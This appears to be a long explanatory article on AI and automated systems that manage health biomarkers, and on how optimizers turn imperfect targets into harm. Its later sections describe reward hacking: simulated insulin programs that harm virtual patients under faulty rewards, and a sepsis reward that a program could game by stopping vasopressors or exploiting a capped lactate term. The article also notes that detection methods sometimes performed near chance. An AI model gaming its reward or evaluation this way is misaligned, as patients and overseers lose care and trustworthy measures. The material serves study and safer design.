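Automated systems help manage blood glucose, anemia and blood pressure, with very different amounts of control. Watches and chatbots give advice, dosing programs in dialysis clinics propose a dose for a doctor to approve, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose every five minutes without anyone's approval. Trial evidence is strongest for the insulin pumps, which have the most control, and weakest for general health agents, which have the least. Since July 2026, Medicare has also paid organizations for reaching biomarker targets with the help of technology.

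### Advice from watches and chatbots

Most consumer products only give advice. Apple Watches calculate a nightly sleep score out of 100, with up to 50 points for sleep duration, 30 for a regular bedtime and 20 for few interruptions. In September 2025 Apple added a feature that checks 30 days of data from the watch's optical heart sensor for signs of high blood pressure, but does not measure blood pressure itself. In Apple's validation study, it flagged about 41 percent of people with high blood pressure and wrongly flagged about 8 percent of people without it. A warning is a good reason to check with a cuff, but not getting one does little to rule out high blood pressure.

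ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, lets users connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and ask questions about their results. OpenAI does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. In October 2025, Google began testing a coach in its Fitbit app that uses the user's data to plan exercise and sleep. Neither product can change a prescription, but users may act on what they read.

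People can make poor health decisions even with a chatbot that answers well on its own. In a randomized trial led by Oxford researchers, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people using their usual sources. The models dated from 2024 and the participants were not ill, so current products may do better with real patients.

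### Google's prototype and an agent that learns from its cases

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu et al., 2025) describes a Google research prototype with three sub-agents, each built on a language model. A data science agent calculates trends in data from wearable devices, a domain expert agent interprets them alongside medical records, and a health coach agent helps the user set goals and make plans. An orchestrator program selects which of them will handle a question. The prototype can only give advice, and Google does not offer it as a product.

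In one example, a user asks about their biggest sleep problem. The agent replies that deep sleep makes up 12.7 percent of their sleep, below a recommended 20 to 25 percent, and that their "readiness score" averages 48.9, below an ideal of 70 to 100. It then asks whether they feel rested when they wake up. Feeling rested is a clinical outcome, while the two numbers are proxies that may not be worth improving.

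Heydari and colleagues evaluated the prototype on ten tasks. Data scientists graded its data analysis plans, and software engineers helped test its code. Automated tests covered 2,145 multiple-choice medical questions and 1,511 descriptions of symptoms. Physicians, health coaches and users rated its answers and conversations. To evaluate the complete system, 20 users and 5 coaches rated conversations about 50 personas. The evaluation took more than 1,100 hours of human work, but none of the ten tasks measured whether anyone's health improved.

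A newer agent, HealthJev, also changes its behavior with experience. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it draws a lesson from each completed case and reuses it later. A smaller model, JevGate, decides which lessons to keep. In a test with 600 lessons, half of which it should have kept, JevGate decided correctly 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some wrong lessons will therefore get through and may affect later advice.

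Li and colleagues tested HealthJev for 90 simulated days with 20 simulated users based on real hospital records. One language model played the users, and another scored each day's conversation from 0 to 1 for qualities such as memory, numerical accuracy, privacy and the response to dangerous readings. HealthJev averaged 0.668, compared with 0.634 for the best competing system and 0.510 for an agent without long-term memory. The users' medical events came from the hospital records, so HealthJev's advice could not affect their health.

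### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 health conversations and scores a model's replies against criteria written by physicians. *LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 22,573 questions about the diet, sleep, activity and emotions of 100 people. One question asks for a person's average sleep duration on each day of the previous week. A program calculates the correct answer from the database of these people's records, and the model gets credit only if its answer matches. With the relevant records included in the prompt, the best of 13 models answered 58.9 percent of the questions correctly.

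This tests whether a model can find and combine measurements. An agent needs this skill, because it cannot manage someone's blood pressure well if it miscalculates the average. But a model could answer every question correctly and still recommend a harmful way to lower that average.

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviewed 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks, including HealthBench, LifeAgentBench and the tasks for Google's prototype. Most of the tasks involve analyzing existing data, and few involve earlier steps such as deciding what to track. A bad proxy usually enters at that earlier step, when someone chooses a sleep score or a glucose curve as the number to improve. The benchmarks grade answers and conversations but don't measure the later health of people who follow the advice.

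### Anemia drugs in dialysis

Dosing programs for anemia have a little more control, because they propose a specific treatment that a clinician then accepts or changes (action with approval). A program uses a dialysis patient's hemoglobin readings and past doses to predict how the patient will respond to different doses of a drug that acts like erythropoietin, then proposes the dose most likely to bring hemoglobin into a target range.

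Fresenius Medical Care, a dialysis company, introduced a program called the Anemia Control Model in three European clinics. Among 752 patients, the share of hemoglobin readings within the target range rose from 70.6 to 76.6 percent, and the median drug dose fell by about a quarter. The study compared care before and after the program's introduction, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the improvement.

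A randomized trial of a similar program, the Smart Anemia Manager, had only 62 patients. Hemoglobin was between 10 and 12 g/dL in 72.5 percent of readings with the program and 61.9 percent with the clinic's standard protocol. The gain came from fewer low readings. Readings above 12 were slightly more common with the program (15.7 percent versus 13.4 percent). The trial was too small to show whether that difference was real, and far too small to detect an effect on strokes or deaths.

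Researchers judged both programs mainly by how often hemoglobin was in range. A range is a safer goal than "as high as possible", because a program aiming for a range should reduce the dose when hemoglobin rises above it. But the program does not check whether the range is right. If a clinic had installed such a program before the trials of higher hemoglobin targets and set it to 13.5 g/dL, a more accurate program would have brought more patients to that harmful level. Those trials led the FDA to warn that aiming above 11 g/dL with these drugs raises the risk of death, heart attack and stroke.

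### AI-guided diabetes programs

Randomized trials have tested several diabetes programs, mostly with glucose as the main measure. Advisor Pro reads data from a glucose sensor and an insulin pump and recommends new pump settings. In a six-month trial, 108 young people with type 1 diabetes had their settings adjusted on the advice of either the program or specialist physicians. Glucose was in the target range about as often with the program (50.2 percent of the time) as with the physicians (51.6 percent).

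Another trial, which gave software more freedom, randomly assigned 32 people with type 2 diabetes to adjust their long-acting insulin with a voice assistant or with standard care. The assistant asked for each day's glucose reading and told the patient what dose to take, following a protocol that a clinician had chosen. The median time to reach a suitable dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days with standard care. After eight weeks, 81 percent of the assistant group had met the glucose goal, compared with 25 percent of the standard care group. The clinician's protocol limited what the assistant could do, so the trial provides little evidence about software that works out its own dosing rules.

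Reinforcement learning programs can learn rules for choosing treatments, and researchers have tried one in hospital. Under physicians' supervision, it recommended insulin doses for 16 patients with type 2 diabetes, and their average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL. The study had no comparison group, and patients' glucose often improves in hospital anyway.

Other programs focus on daily habits. A trial compared an AI-powered app with programs led by human coaches in 368 adults who had prediabetes and were overweight. After a year, 31.7 percent of those referred to the app and 31.9 percent of those referred to coaches had met a combined goal based on weight, exercise and HbA1c. This is good evidence that the app can replace a coach for reaching that goal, but the trial did not test whether either program reduces heart attacks.

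The company Twin Health runs a program that combines a glucose sensor, an activity tracker, a scale and a blood pressure cuff. Its software predicts how a person's glucose will respond to food, sleep and exercise, and recommends changes through an app. Human coaches and clinicians support the patient, and the clinicians control the drugs. In a year-long randomized trial with 150 people with type 2 diabetes, 71 percent of the program group had an HbA1c below 6.5 percent while taking no diabetes drug other than metformin, compared with about 2 percent of the usual-care group.

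Stopping drugs can save money and avoid side effects. But under this measure of success, taking any drug except metformin counts as a failure. Use of GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, fell from 41 to 6 percent in the program group. Some GLP-1 drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes in people at high risk, partly through effects other than lower glucose. Stopping the drug could deprive such a patient of these effects while HbA1c still looked excellent. The trial was too small to show whether this happened.

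### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Patients answer questions about their health and current drugs, and the software either renews the prescription or refers them to a doctor. Utah waived rules that reserve this decision for licensed professionals, using a legal process for relaxing rules during AI tests.

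Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software may act alone in that class. It also cannot start a new drug, so it has far fewer ways to improve a biomarker than a program that chooses among treatments. The main danger is that it will renew a drug the patient should stop taking. For example, a patient on a blood pressure drug may have perfect readings but feel dizzy on standing, and the software can detect this only if it asks the right question and the patient answers accurately.

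The state's medical board objected to the pilot. Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its software's treatment plans had matched physicians' plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. This is weak evidence for renewals, because urgent care mostly involves new, short-term problems, while a renewal depends on noticing what has changed since a doctor last saw the patient. Agreement with physicians is also only a proxy for good care. If physicians habitually renew a drug that no longer helps, a program that agrees with them will too.

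### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest example of closed-loop control in daily life. Every five minutes, a program uses a reading from a continuous glucose monitor to control an insulin pump. One widely used program, Control-IQ, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and normally aims to keep it between about 112 and 160 mg/dL. It gives more insulin if it predicts a higher level, less if it predicts a lower one, and none if it predicts a level below 70. Most systems are not fully automatic, because users still tell the pump when they eat.

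In a six-month trial, 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without automatic control. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent with Control-IQ but stayed at about 59 percent in the other group. The difference between the groups was more than two and a half hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell slightly, and nobody in either group had severe low blood glucose.

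Researchers have since tested automated insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes. Among 319 people who already used insulin, average HbA1c fell from 8.2 to 7.3 percent in 13 weeks with an automated system and from 8.1 to 7.7 percent without one. The evidence that lower HbA1c leads to better outcomes is weaker in type 2 than in type 1 diabetes.

The improvement in glucose is likely to help people with type 1 diabetes. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, published in 1993, randomly assigned 1,441 people to intensive or conventional insulin treatment. Intensive treatment cut the risk of developing diabetic eye disease by about three-quarters, but roughly tripled the rate of severe low blood glucose. Automated delivery also uses insulin, which people with type 1 diabetes need anyway, and lowers average glucose without that increase in severe lows.

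The design also makes some errors easy to correct. Too much insulin makes glucose fall within an hour or two, and the program, which already measures glucose, responds by giving less insulin. A blood pressure reading, by contrast, would not reveal that a drug is slowly raising the risk of a fatal heart rhythm.

The program still depends on its sensor. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors could give falsely low readings over long periods. It had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, including seven deaths, that may have been linked to the fault. A person or program that acts on a falsely low reading will withhold insulin from someone who needs it, and the displayed glucose will not show the mistake.

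### How Medicare pays for reaching targets

Medicare's ACCESS test pays organizations for results and lets them choose their own mix of software, devices and staff. It began on July 5, 2026, with tracks for four groups of conditions. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and tobacco use will follow in spring 2027. By April 2026, CMS had accepted more than 150 organizations, most of which had never served Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care clinicians. *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (NCPA, 2026) reports that in November pharmacists were expecting questions from patients because CMS was mailing letters about the test.

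Withings, which makes scales and blood pressure cuffs, has also launched an AI-backed service that combines its devices with its own medical group, according to *Withings Medical Launches AI-Backed Clinical Service for Continuous Chronic Disease Management* (Pennic, 2026). An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets organizations use some digital devices without the FDA authorization they would normally need, if patients give additional consent (CMS, *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*). Manufacturers may have to follow a plan, discussed with the FDA, for reducing risks and collecting performance data.

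CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the targets through 2027. The required fall in systolic pressure is 15 mm Hg, up from 10 mm Hg in CMS's earlier example. The table gives the main targets in the track for people with diabetes, kidney disease or diseased arteries. A patient meets a target by reaching the listed level or improving by the listed amount.

| Measure | Patients it applies to | Level | Improvement |
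|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Everyone in the track | Below 130 mm Hg | Down 15 mm Hg |
| HbA1c | People with diabetes | Below 7.5 percent | Down 1 percentage point |
| LDL cholesterol | People with abnormal blood fats or diseased arteries | Below 100 mg/dL, or below 70 with diseased arteries | Down 30 mg/dL |
| Weight | Everyone in the track | Body mass index below 30, with no more than 5 percent weight gain | Down 5 percent |

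CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) lists the lower LDL limit for people with diseased arteries. A separate track for people at an earlier stage has the same blood pressure and weight targets, and an HbA1c target of below 6.5 percent for people with prediabetes.

The glucose target is much less aggressive than the one that caused harm in ACCORD, and the 7.5 percent level falls within that trial's range for standard treatment. The payment also does not increase as HbA1c falls further, so an organization earns the same for a patient at 7.4 percent as for one at 5.9 percent.

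### What one more success is worth

Medicare pays $336 of the $420 full payment for a patient's first year in this track, and the patient normally owes the rest. CMS pays half of Medicare's share in monthly installments and withholds the other half, $168, until it has the results. It releases all of the withheld money only if the organization reaches the 50 percent success threshold, and a patient who meets three of four targets counts as a failure.

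This gives some patients much more financial value than others. Under the formula in the request for applications, an organization with 1,000 patients and 400 successes would receive 80 percent of Medicare's full $336,000 payment. One more success would raise its income by $672, twice what Medicare pays for that patient's year. Successes beyond the 500th add nothing. Successes also add nothing while the total is below 250, because CMS limits the deduction to half of the full amount.

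An organization just short of 50 percent therefore gains most from patients who are close to a target. Someone whose systolic pressure falls from 131 to 129 mm Hg meets the blood pressure target, but someone whose pressure falls from 170 to 156, who probably benefits far more, does not. The option to succeed by improvement reduces this problem, since without it the second patient would have had to get below 130. CMS included this option partly to keep organizations from avoiding people who start far from the target.

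Medicare pays for drugs separately, so a second blood pressure drug costs the organization little, while weeks of coaching on diet and exercise may cost it a lot. The drug may still be the right choice, since established blood pressure drugs have strong evidence behind them. But the organization has a financial reason to prefer drugs even for a patient who would do better with fewer of them.

For blood pressure, CMS requires a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits its readings, prohibits manual entry, and uses an average of at least three readings. This excludes estimates from a watch. Only the final result affects whether a patient counts as a success. In the blood pressure and diabetes tracks, an organization may report that result up to 90 days before the end of the year. CMS uses later readings for monitoring but does not cancel the success if they worsen.

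### Lower limits and exclusions

The blood pressure, HbA1c and LDL targets have no lower limits. A systolic pressure of 95 mm Hg meets the blood pressure target as fully as one of 125, and an HbA1c that is low because of repeated, dangerously low glucose meets the HbA1c target. The weight target limits gain but not loss, so a patient who loses 5 percent of their weight because of an undiagnosed cancer meets it. Organizations earn no extra money for going below the targets, but one that wants to be sure of the final blood pressure reading has a reason to aim for a systolic pressure comfortably below 130.

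The chronic pain track shows how CMS could add a limit. A patient counts as a success if their physical function improves and pain interferes less with their life, provided their pain intensity has not risen by more than 2 points on a standard pain scale. An organization therefore gets no credit for improving a patient's function if their pain becomes much worse. A similar rule in the blood pressure tracks might require that the patient had not fainted or fallen.

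CMS instead tries to exclude the most vulnerable people. The blood pressure and diabetes tracks exclude people with severe heart failure, advanced kidney disease, moderate to severe dementia or active eating disorders, as well as people who are pregnant, in hospice care, in long-term nursing homes, or frail and aged 81 or over. Organizations may add their own exclusions for safety if they explain why.

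These exclusions remove many of the people for whom a standard target would be most dangerous, but a frail 75-year-old can still enroll. The pain track excludes people at high risk of falling. The exclusion lists for the blood pressure tracks do not mention fall risk, even though blood pressure drugs can cause fainting. In March 2026 CMS said another paper on scoring and exclusions would follow, so the rules may become stricter.

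### Would Medicare notice harm?

Besides watching for overtreatment, CMS requires each organization to have a physician as medical director and a written plan for handling adverse events. It also plans to publish each organization's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were. These safeguards could reveal reckless treatment, but they are less likely to reveal a small increase in risk from care that follows the guidelines, which individual doctors could easily miss.

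The success rate that determines payment does not directly count such harms. It also excludes patients who become ineligible during the year. The list of exclusions suggests that this includes people who enter hospice or a long-term nursing home, so some of the worst outcomes may not lower an organization's success rate. For patients with diabetes or kidney disease, the organization must report kidney function at the start of the year, but a later decline does not affect payment.

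The best protection is a randomized evaluation. CMS randomly assigns eligible people to ACCESS or to a comparison group that continues with ordinary Medicare care, at first in a ratio of nine to one. Researchers can then use insurance claims and surveys to compare the groups' health, including outcomes the targets don't cover. Few commercial health programs are tested this way. The comparison could show that patients are doing worse even if nearly all of them meet their targets.

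But the comparison group is small, and its members have to stay out of the program for only 12 months. If 100,000 people took part and 4 percent died within a year, the difference in death rates between the groups would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Intensive treatment in the ACCORD trial raised the annual death rate by about 0.3 points, so the evaluation could miss a harm of that size in its first year.

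## How could an AI optimizer turn an imperfect target into harm?

An AI optimizer can make a surrogate failure worse because it searches for whatever improves its score. Doctors in the 1980s had only a few drugs for suppressing extra heartbeats. A program can compare thousands of combinations of drugs, doses and timings, and the combination with the best reading is more likely than the others to have a reading that overstates its benefit.

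In simulations, programs that pursued a badly chosen score left virtual patients much worse off than a standard controller did. Studies of hospital records have found that a program can pass the usual tests and still recommend less treatment when a patient appears sicker. No learned program treated real patients in any of these studies. The evidence from patients is indirect and comes from trials such as NICE-SUGAR, in which hospital staff followed a simple algorithm towards a harmful target.

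### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when someone optimizes it.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also favors large errors | A program tries ten drugs and keeps the one with the lowest blood pressure readings, some of which were low by luck |
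| Extremal | The optimizer leaves the range in which anyone has checked the measure | A program reaches a systolic pressure of 100 mm Hg with a combination of five drugs that no trial has tested |
| Causal | The optimizer changes the measure in a way that does not affect the outcome | A treatment lowers a person's biological-age score by erasing the traces of smoking from their DNA |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal manipulates the measure | A clinic that earns money for readings below 130 measures again until it gets one |

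The causal variant can occur without AI, and it can contribute to a surrogate paradox even when doctors test a single drug. Searching through more options mainly strengthens the regressional and extremal variants, because a program that tries more treatments finds more readings that look good by chance and more treatments that differ from ordinary care.

The adversarial variant usually involves people, but a program can produce a similar result without any intention to deceive. The hypothetical program that stops suggesting blood tests is an example.

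### How a search selects for error

Suppose a program measures how much each of many treatments improves a marker, on a scale where one unit of improvement should mean one unit of benefit to the patient. The measured gain, M, is the sum of the true benefit, B, and an error, E:

M = B + E

The error includes faulty readings and luck, but also off-pathway effects, which make the marker a poor guide to the outcome. Assume that B and E are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance. The average benefit of treatments with a measured gain of m is then

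E[B | M = m] = m × Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(E)) = m / 2.

Benefit and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any gain, and a gain of 2 units implies an expected benefit of only 1 unit. If both have a standard deviation of 1 unit, about 8 percent of the treatments with a 2-unit gain harm the patient.

An overestimate can also cause harm by making a treatment look worth its side effects. Suppose the side effects cancel out 1.5 units of benefit. A program that used the 2-unit estimate without correcting it would calculate a net gain of 0.5 units, when the patient would on average have a net loss of 0.5 units.

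Searching through more treatments increases the overestimate. The best of 10 treatments has an average measured gain of 2.2 units and an average true benefit of 1.1. The best of 1,000 has an average measured gain of 4.6 and an average true benefit of 2.3. Because the true benefit also doubles, the larger search is still worthwhile when errors are normally distributed. A designer who knew the two variances could correct the overestimate by halving every measured gain.

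This correction fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. The last column of the table shows the result if 1 error in 100 comes from a normal distribution ten times as wide.

| Measured gain | Expected benefit with normal errors | Expected benefit with occasional very large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
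| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Measured gains of 2 or 4 units imply almost the same true benefit as before. But true benefits of 3 or 4 units are so rare that a measured gain of 6 or 8 nearly always comes from a large error. The treatment that looks best can therefore help less than one that looks merely good. If the errors follow a power law, which has a still heavier tail, and the benefits remain normally distributed, the expected benefit falls towards zero as the measured gain increases. Any side effect then makes the treatment harmful on average.

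Faulty sensors, mixed-up blood samples and drugs that interfere with a laboratory test can occasionally produce large errors. A careful doctor would repeat a test that showed an astonishing improvement, but a program that simply picks the highest number would act on the result. Repeating the test helps with faulty readings and luck, but not with off-pathway effects, which the readings do not show.

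### Insulin dosing in a simulator

Researchers can test a faulty reward for insulin dosing without endangering anyone by using an FDA-approved computer simulator of type 1 diabetes. The simulated patients eat meals and wear glucose sensors that make errors. Every five minutes, a program uses the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses to set the next dose.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained programs of different sizes in this simulator. They rewarded the programs for reducing a measure of glucose-related health risk, but treated low treatment cost as the true goal, as it might be for a patient who struggles to afford insulin. The larger programs reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose more than the smaller ones did, but used more insulin. Their treatment left the simulated patients healthier but cost more overall, assuming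 $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin dosing. More capable programs did worse on the true goal in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the decline was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, programs were rewarded for a high average speed. Small programs helped cars merge onto a highway, but larger ones stopped a car on the entry ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the traffic on the ramp stuck.

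In most cases the faulty reward and the true goal remained positively correlated, so a positive correlation does not rule out this kind of failure. Comparing a program's decisions with those of a trusted smaller program did not reliably reveal the failure. Each of three detection methods performed close to chance, or worse, in at least one traffic or epidemic test. The abrupt declines did not occur in the insulin simulation, but the declines elsewhere are a reason to retest a health program after an upgrade, even if the old version was safe.

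The later paper *Correlated Proxies* reversed the roles in the insulin simulator, so that the true goal was the patient's health and the faulty reward prioritized saving money on insulin. The table shows the median health score, in thousands, from five training runs with the best setting for each kind of limit. Scores closer to zero are better.

| How the program learned | Health score |
|---|---|
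| Imitating a standard insulin controller | −72.6 |
| Faulty reward without limits | −599.0 |
| Faulty reward, with each dose kept close to the controller's | −73.4 |
| Faulty reward, with doses and the resulting glucose levels kept close to the controller's | −47.6 |
| Reward for health itself | −43.4 |

Without limits, the score was about eight times as bad as the standard controller's. This shows that a faulty reward can severely harm simulated patients, but not how often it would do so in practice. A designer who cared about patients would be unlikely to choose this reward, and the researchers adjusted the training settings to ensure reward hacking when there were no limits.

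Keeping each dose close to the controller's did no better than simple imitation. Giving slightly too little insulin looks harmless on its own, but the program chooses a dose 288 times a day, and the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Also keeping glucose levels close to those under the controller worked much better, and even the faulty reward then led to better health than imitation did. This suggests that a reviewer who approves each small change in treatment as reasonable can still miss a dangerous trend.

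### How far can a program safely depart from ordinary care?

*Correlated Proxies* also gives a mathematical guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under ordinary care. Let D be a measure of how far a new policy departs from ordinary care, both in its actions and in the conditions that patients end up in. D is zero if nothing changes. If gains are measured in standard deviations under ordinary care, then

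true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r.

Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.5 and a small departure, D = 0.25, has a true gain of at least (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.25. A bolder policy might have a proxy gain of 1.0 but a departure of D = 4. The lower bound on its true gain is then (1.0 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so it could be worse than ordinary care even though its proxy gain is twice as large.

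The guarantee applies only to policies that choose treatments ordinary care sometimes uses, so it doesn't cover a new drug or an untried combination. Calculating r also requires data on the true outcome.

Staying close to ordinary care protects patients from an AI program's new mistakes, but ordinary care may itself be harmful. In 1988 it included giving encainide to many people with extra heartbeats, so a program that stayed close to it would have kept recommending the drug.

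### A reward for treating sepsis

Researchers have tried to learn treatment policies from hospital records most often in intensive care. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 17,898 patients. Every four hours, its program chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

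The reward depended on two measurements. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, and more points mean worse function. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If ΔSOFA and ΔLactate are the changes over four hours, the reward was

−0.125 × ΔSOFA − 2 × tanh(ΔLactate),

minus a further 0.025 if the SOFA score was above zero and had not changed. The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, so that one extreme lactate reading cannot dominate. At the end, the program received +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died.

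For example, if SOFA falls from 8 to 6 and lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L, the reward is 0.25 for SOFA plus 1.52 for lactate, or 1.77 in total. A 1 mmol/L fall in lactate adds about as much reward as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the scale.

The cap on the lactate term, though it looks sensible, creates an unintended incentive, because the program can gain points when lactate rises sharply and then falls back gradually. Suppose lactate jumps from 3 to 8 in one step, then falls by 1 in each of the next five. The jump subtracts 2.0 points and the five falls add 7.6, so the program gains 5.6 points although the patient's lactate is back where it started. Since survival and death differ by 30 points, this gain would offset an increase of almost 19 percentage points in the risk of death. Without the cap, the rise and the falls would cancel out. Nothing in the published results suggests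 that the program learned to exploit this, and fluids and vasopressors may not give it enough control over lactate to do so.

Another problem is that the SOFA score partly measures treatment. In the standard version, patients get 4 points for the circulatory system if they receive more than 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, per kilogram per minute. They get 3 points for that dose or a lower one. Someone with low blood pressure who receives no vasopressor gets only 1 point.

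The program can therefore improve the score through its own action, whatever happens to the patient. Stopping a high dose of norepinephrine lowers SOFA by 3 points and produces a reward of 0.375, even if the patient's blood pressure then falls too low. Starting the drug in someone who needs it raises SOFA and reduces the reward.

The lactate term in this formula offers some protection that a reward based on SOFA alone would lack, since a rise of just 0.2 mmol/L would cancel the gain from stopping the drug. The rise must come within the same four hours to do so, although a later rise or a death would still count against the program. The results don't show whether the problem affected the program's decisions. The program used vasopressors sparingly, but so did the doctors whose records it learned from.

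Raghu and colleagues found that patients with moderate SOFA scores died least often when their doctors gave roughly the doses the program would have chosen. This is weak evidence for the program, because patients who receive unusual doses may be sicker to begin with. Among the most severely ill patients, survival was not highest when doctors' doses matched the program's. The records contained few such patients, and the researchers advised against relying on the program for them.

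*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) built simulated sepsis patients from hospital records and rewarded programs for a lower SOFA score, with a penalty for using vasopressors. It kept lactate out of the reward and used it as a separate safety check. Programs trained on a model of the individual patient averaged a SOFA score of 6.41 when they adjusted treatment at fixed times. When they could also choose the timing, the score improved to 6.20, but the share of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L fell from 97.5 to 96.0 percent.

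These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and each program was trained only once, so they may be due to chance. The design is still useful because lactate was not part of the reward. If it had been, a program could have improved either lactate or SOFA at the expense of the other, and the final score would not have shown this.

### Rewarding a range in tube feeding

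Rewarding an optimizer for keeping a marker within a range avoids the incentive to push it ever lower. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for tube feeding in intensive care. Its program learned from the records of 11,378 patients and set calories, protein and water every four hours. It earned rewards for keeping glucose between 100 and 180 mg/dL, phosphate between 2.5 and 4.5 mg/dL, and sodium between 135 and 145 mmol/L.

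For each marker, let u be the distance from the middle of the range, divided by half the width of the range. Before scaling, the reward was

1 − |u| inside the range, and 1 − (u² + 1) / 2 outside it.

A glucose level of 140 mg/dL scores 1, a level of 180 scores 0 and a level of 220 scores −1.5. This scoring sensibly penalizes large deviations much more than small ones. But a level of 60 also scores −1.5, although low glucose is usually the more urgent danger.

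The formula also uses the average of the readings in each time window. A patient whose glucose was 50 at one reading and 230 at the next would average 140 and earn the maximum reward, despite two dangerous readings. Using the minimum reading as well as the average would solve this problem.

Survival earned +15 and death −15, as in the sepsis program. The researchers scaled the marker rewards so that they typically totaled 20 percent of the reward for survival. They also tried values from zero to 50 percent. Estimated mortality was lowest at 20 percent, and larger values shifted the program's choices away from survival.

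Tan and colleagues estimated that 18.8 percent of patients would die under DeepEN's policy, compared with 22.8 percent under the clinicians' decisions. Glucose would also be in range for 76.9 percent of readings, compared with 72.1 percent. If the mortality estimate is right, DeepEN would save 40 lives per 1,000 patients.

However, nobody received DeepEN's recommendations. To estimate mortality, the researchers grouped past patients by how much reward a model predicted for them and recorded each group's mortality rate. They then looked up the rate that matched DeepEN's average predicted reward. But patients with high predicted rewards may have survived because they were less ill, in which case changing the feeding plan would not give other patients the same chance of survival.

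Patients whose feeding differed more from DeepEN's recommendations were more likely to die, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, weight and SOFA score. They found no such link for differences from a random policy's recommendations. This suggests that DeepEN learned something related to survival, but other differences in illness could still explain the result.

### Copying doctors who had stopped treatment

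A program that imitates doctors can learn a harmful rule without any faulty biomarker reward. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) audited two sepsis programs trained on hospital records. MedDT learned to predict doctors' next doses from the patient's condition and previous doses. HCT-RL, which Ren and Liao designed, could not see previous doses and learned partly from a reward.

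MedDT looked better on both standard tests. It predicted the doctors' doses more accurately, and its policy had a slightly higher estimated value, at 65.3 compared with 63.4.

In the audit, Ren and Liao tested how each program responded to lactate by replacing a patient's readings with each of 15 fixed levels and leaving the rest of the record unchanged. High lactate is a sign of danger, and guidelines recommend using it to guide more intensive treatment. HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10 percent as lactate rose, but MedDT reduced it by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels.

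Ren and Liao think MedDT copied end-of-life care. Patients with very high lactate are often dying, and doctors may then focus on comfort instead of prolonging life. The records show the lower doses but not the reason for them. Stopping treatment may have been the right decision for those patients, but it would be a terrible one for a patient who wanted treatment and could recover.

This explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the records because they do not label end-of-life care. Changing lactate alone also creates combinations of readings that may never occur in real patients, and a program can respond oddly to those. The lactate results come from one training run of each program. HCT-RL responded in the right direction, but that is only a minimum requirement and does not show that its treatment would save lives.

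The audit complicates the advice to keep a program close to ordinary care. MedDT stayed closer to the doctors' doses than HCT-RL did, and it could have picked up the rule that way. Designers would need to find out which decisions were meant to help patients recover before using hospital records as a safe starting point.

### Are frequent rewards safer than a reward for survival?

Rewarding only survival would avoid faulty biomarkers, but *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that programs with such rare rewards exploit accidental patterns in the data. It cites the AI Clinician, a 2018 sepsis program whose reward depended on whether patients survived for 90 days. A later analysis found that the program's policy was sensitive to how the researchers had grouped patients' conditions, and that its apparent advantage over doctors came partly from the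 evaluation method.

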